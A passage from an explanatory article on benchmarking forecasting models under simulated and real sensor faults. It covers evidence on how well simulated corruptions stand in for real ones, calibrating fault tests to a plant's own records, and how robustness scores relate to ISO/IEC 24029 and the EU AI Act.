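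Agreement was better in a study that compared simulated corruptions with similar real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They compared scores on 15 simulated corruptions with scores on photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation between the average scores was 0.76. It was slightly higher when they used each model's score on its worst simulated corruption instead of the average, which mildly supports the worst-case scores in SensorFault-Bench.

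The agreement was uneven:

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. A simulated fault may therefore not represent the real fault it is named after, so each one should be compared with its real counterpart.

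Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so part of the overall correlation may come from some models being better in all conditions. A similar effect appears in forecasting. On the traffic data in SensorFault-Bench, the seven forecasters' errors without faults have a rank correlation of 0.71 with their errors in the worst fault scenario. A high correlation between models' results under simulated and recorded faults would be weak evidence that simulated faults can stand for real ones if accuracy without faults could produce it alone.

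For sensors, the closest evidence is about programs that detect faults. Attarha and Förster recorded temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide with healthy and faulty sensors. Some of the faulty sensors had aged, one was contaminated with soil, and the researchers had damaged others with heat. They trained classifiers on healthy readings and simulated faults, then tested them on the real faulty readings. The table gives the accuracy of one type, a support vector machine.

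| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, contaminated sensor | Temperature | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 61.3% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| Simulated bias | 70.5% | 79.3% | 38.6% | 81.3% |
| Simulated gain error | 79.3% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 87.6% |
| Simulated noise, bias and gain error together | 84.4% | 83.4% | 65.7% | 88.6% |
| Real faults | 85.3% | 84.8% | 63.1% | 88.9% |

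Training on the combined simulation scored within about 1.5 percentage points of training on real faults for humidity and carbon dioxide, and slightly higher for temperature. Training on simulated drift did much worse. In the two humidity tests, the drift-trained classifier's other scores match those of a classifier that labels every reading normal, so it detected no faults. Real damage evidently changed several properties of the readings at once, which is another reason not to rely only on single faults.

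These figures overstate how well the simulations work, because Attarha and Förster report results for the fault sizes that worked best. The conclusion also depends on the classifier. On the degraded humidity sensor, a convolutional network reached 86.4% after training on simulated gain errors with noise but only 62.3% after training on real faults.

No one appears to have published a test of the same forecasting models on both simulated and recorded sensor faults, which is the comparison needed to settle whether one can stand for the other. Windmann and colleagues propose field studies of this kind. A single study in which the results agreed would not be enough, because Brandt and colleagues found that model rankings shifted substantially across nine datasets even though the simulated faults were the same. For now, a very large weakness under a simulated fault is worth taking seriously, but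 a small difference in rank is weak evidence of which model will do better in a plant.

### Calibrating a test to one site

A plant can reduce this uncertainty using its own records. The first step is to find past faults in maintenance logs, calibration reports and archived readings, and to record the duration, affected sensors, error in physical units and operating conditions for each.

The test must then use the errors at their real sizes, converted to standardised units. Drawing from the logged sizes is better than spreading severity evenly up to the largest. For example, if five checks found biases of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 2 °C, their mean square would be 0.85 °C², while biases spread evenly between 0 and 2 °C would have a mean square of 1.33 °C². For a last-value forecaster, the even spread would overstate the added squared error by more than half.

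To treat duration with the same care, the tester can run the forecaster every hour from the first faulty reading until the last one leaves the history, rather than placing the fault once at random. For a 48-hour fault, this produces 143 forecasts, with those made during and after the fault in the same proportions as in operation.

The next step is to list the sensors that share a battery, cable, fuse or gateway. Random selection will almost never pick out one of these groups, so the test has to switch off each group deliberately. If 40 sensors are connected to four gateways, ten to each, a program that picks ten sensors at random will choose all ten from the same gateway about once in 212 million tries.

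The last quantity is how often each fault occurs. If a share $p_k$ of all forecasts is made during or shortly after fault $k$, and the faults do not overlap, the average error is

$$\Big(1-\sum_k p_k\Big)\,\text{MSE}_c+\sum_k p_k\,\text{MSE}_k$$

How often faults occur can reverse a choice of model based only on the worst scenario. On the traffic data, ModernTCN has a lower error than PatchTST when data are missing (0.728 against 0.759) but a higher error without faults (0.575 against 0.453). ModernTCN therefore has the lower average error only if gaps affect more than about 80% of forecasts. An engineer might still prefer it if mistakes during an outage are especially serious.

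Some recorded episodes should be kept out of the calibration and used to check it. The check needs two records of the same hours, one faulty and one correct. A plant can obtain them by leaving a faulty sensor in place beside its replacement, much as Attarha and Förster placed healthy and faulty sensors together. The engineer can then simulate the fault on the correct record and see whether the models rank the same way as on the faulty one. Seven models are few for this purpose, because two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.78 or below −0.78 about 5% of the time.

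A test calibrated to past faults may miss a new one, so it makes sense to run the benchmark's standard scenarios as well. This also keeps the results comparable with published scores.

### What a good score permits

A bad score on simulated faults is stronger evidence than a good one. If a model fails on a simulated history, it will produce the same bad forecast whenever a real fault creates that history, so the engineer only has to decide whether such a history is plausible. A good score applies only to the faults in the test.

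A good score on simulated faults justifies moving a model to the next stage of testing, but not using it for a safety function. Windmann and colleagues say that their scores cannot certify safety or determine operating limits. For deployment decisions, they recommend checking the errors for each channel and forecast hour against limits based on the consequences of a mistake. An average over 10,000 histories can hide a few dangerous forecasts.

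Recorded episodes give stronger evidence, but there are usually few of them. If a model stays within its limits in 20 out of 20 independent episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

International standards describe methods for assessing robustness but set no pass mark. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a 2021 technical report on the robustness of neural networks, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For a linear forecaster with weights $w_i$, a short proof shows that adding the same offset, of size at most $b$, to all readings shifts the forecast by at most $b\,|\sum w_i|$. Tests on sampled faults cannot guarantee such a bound. However, a proof for small offsets does not cover a frozen sensor.

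Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup plans and technical redundancy as ways to do this but sets no numerical threshold. High-risk systems include safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity. A forecast that helps keep a power grid stable could fall under the rule, but one used only to plan maintenance staffing probably would not.

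The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as traffic and energy supply, so suppliers should check the date in the current consolidated text. A fault benchmark can help show that a supplier has taken resilience seriously, but a benchmark score alone does not establish compliance with Article 15.
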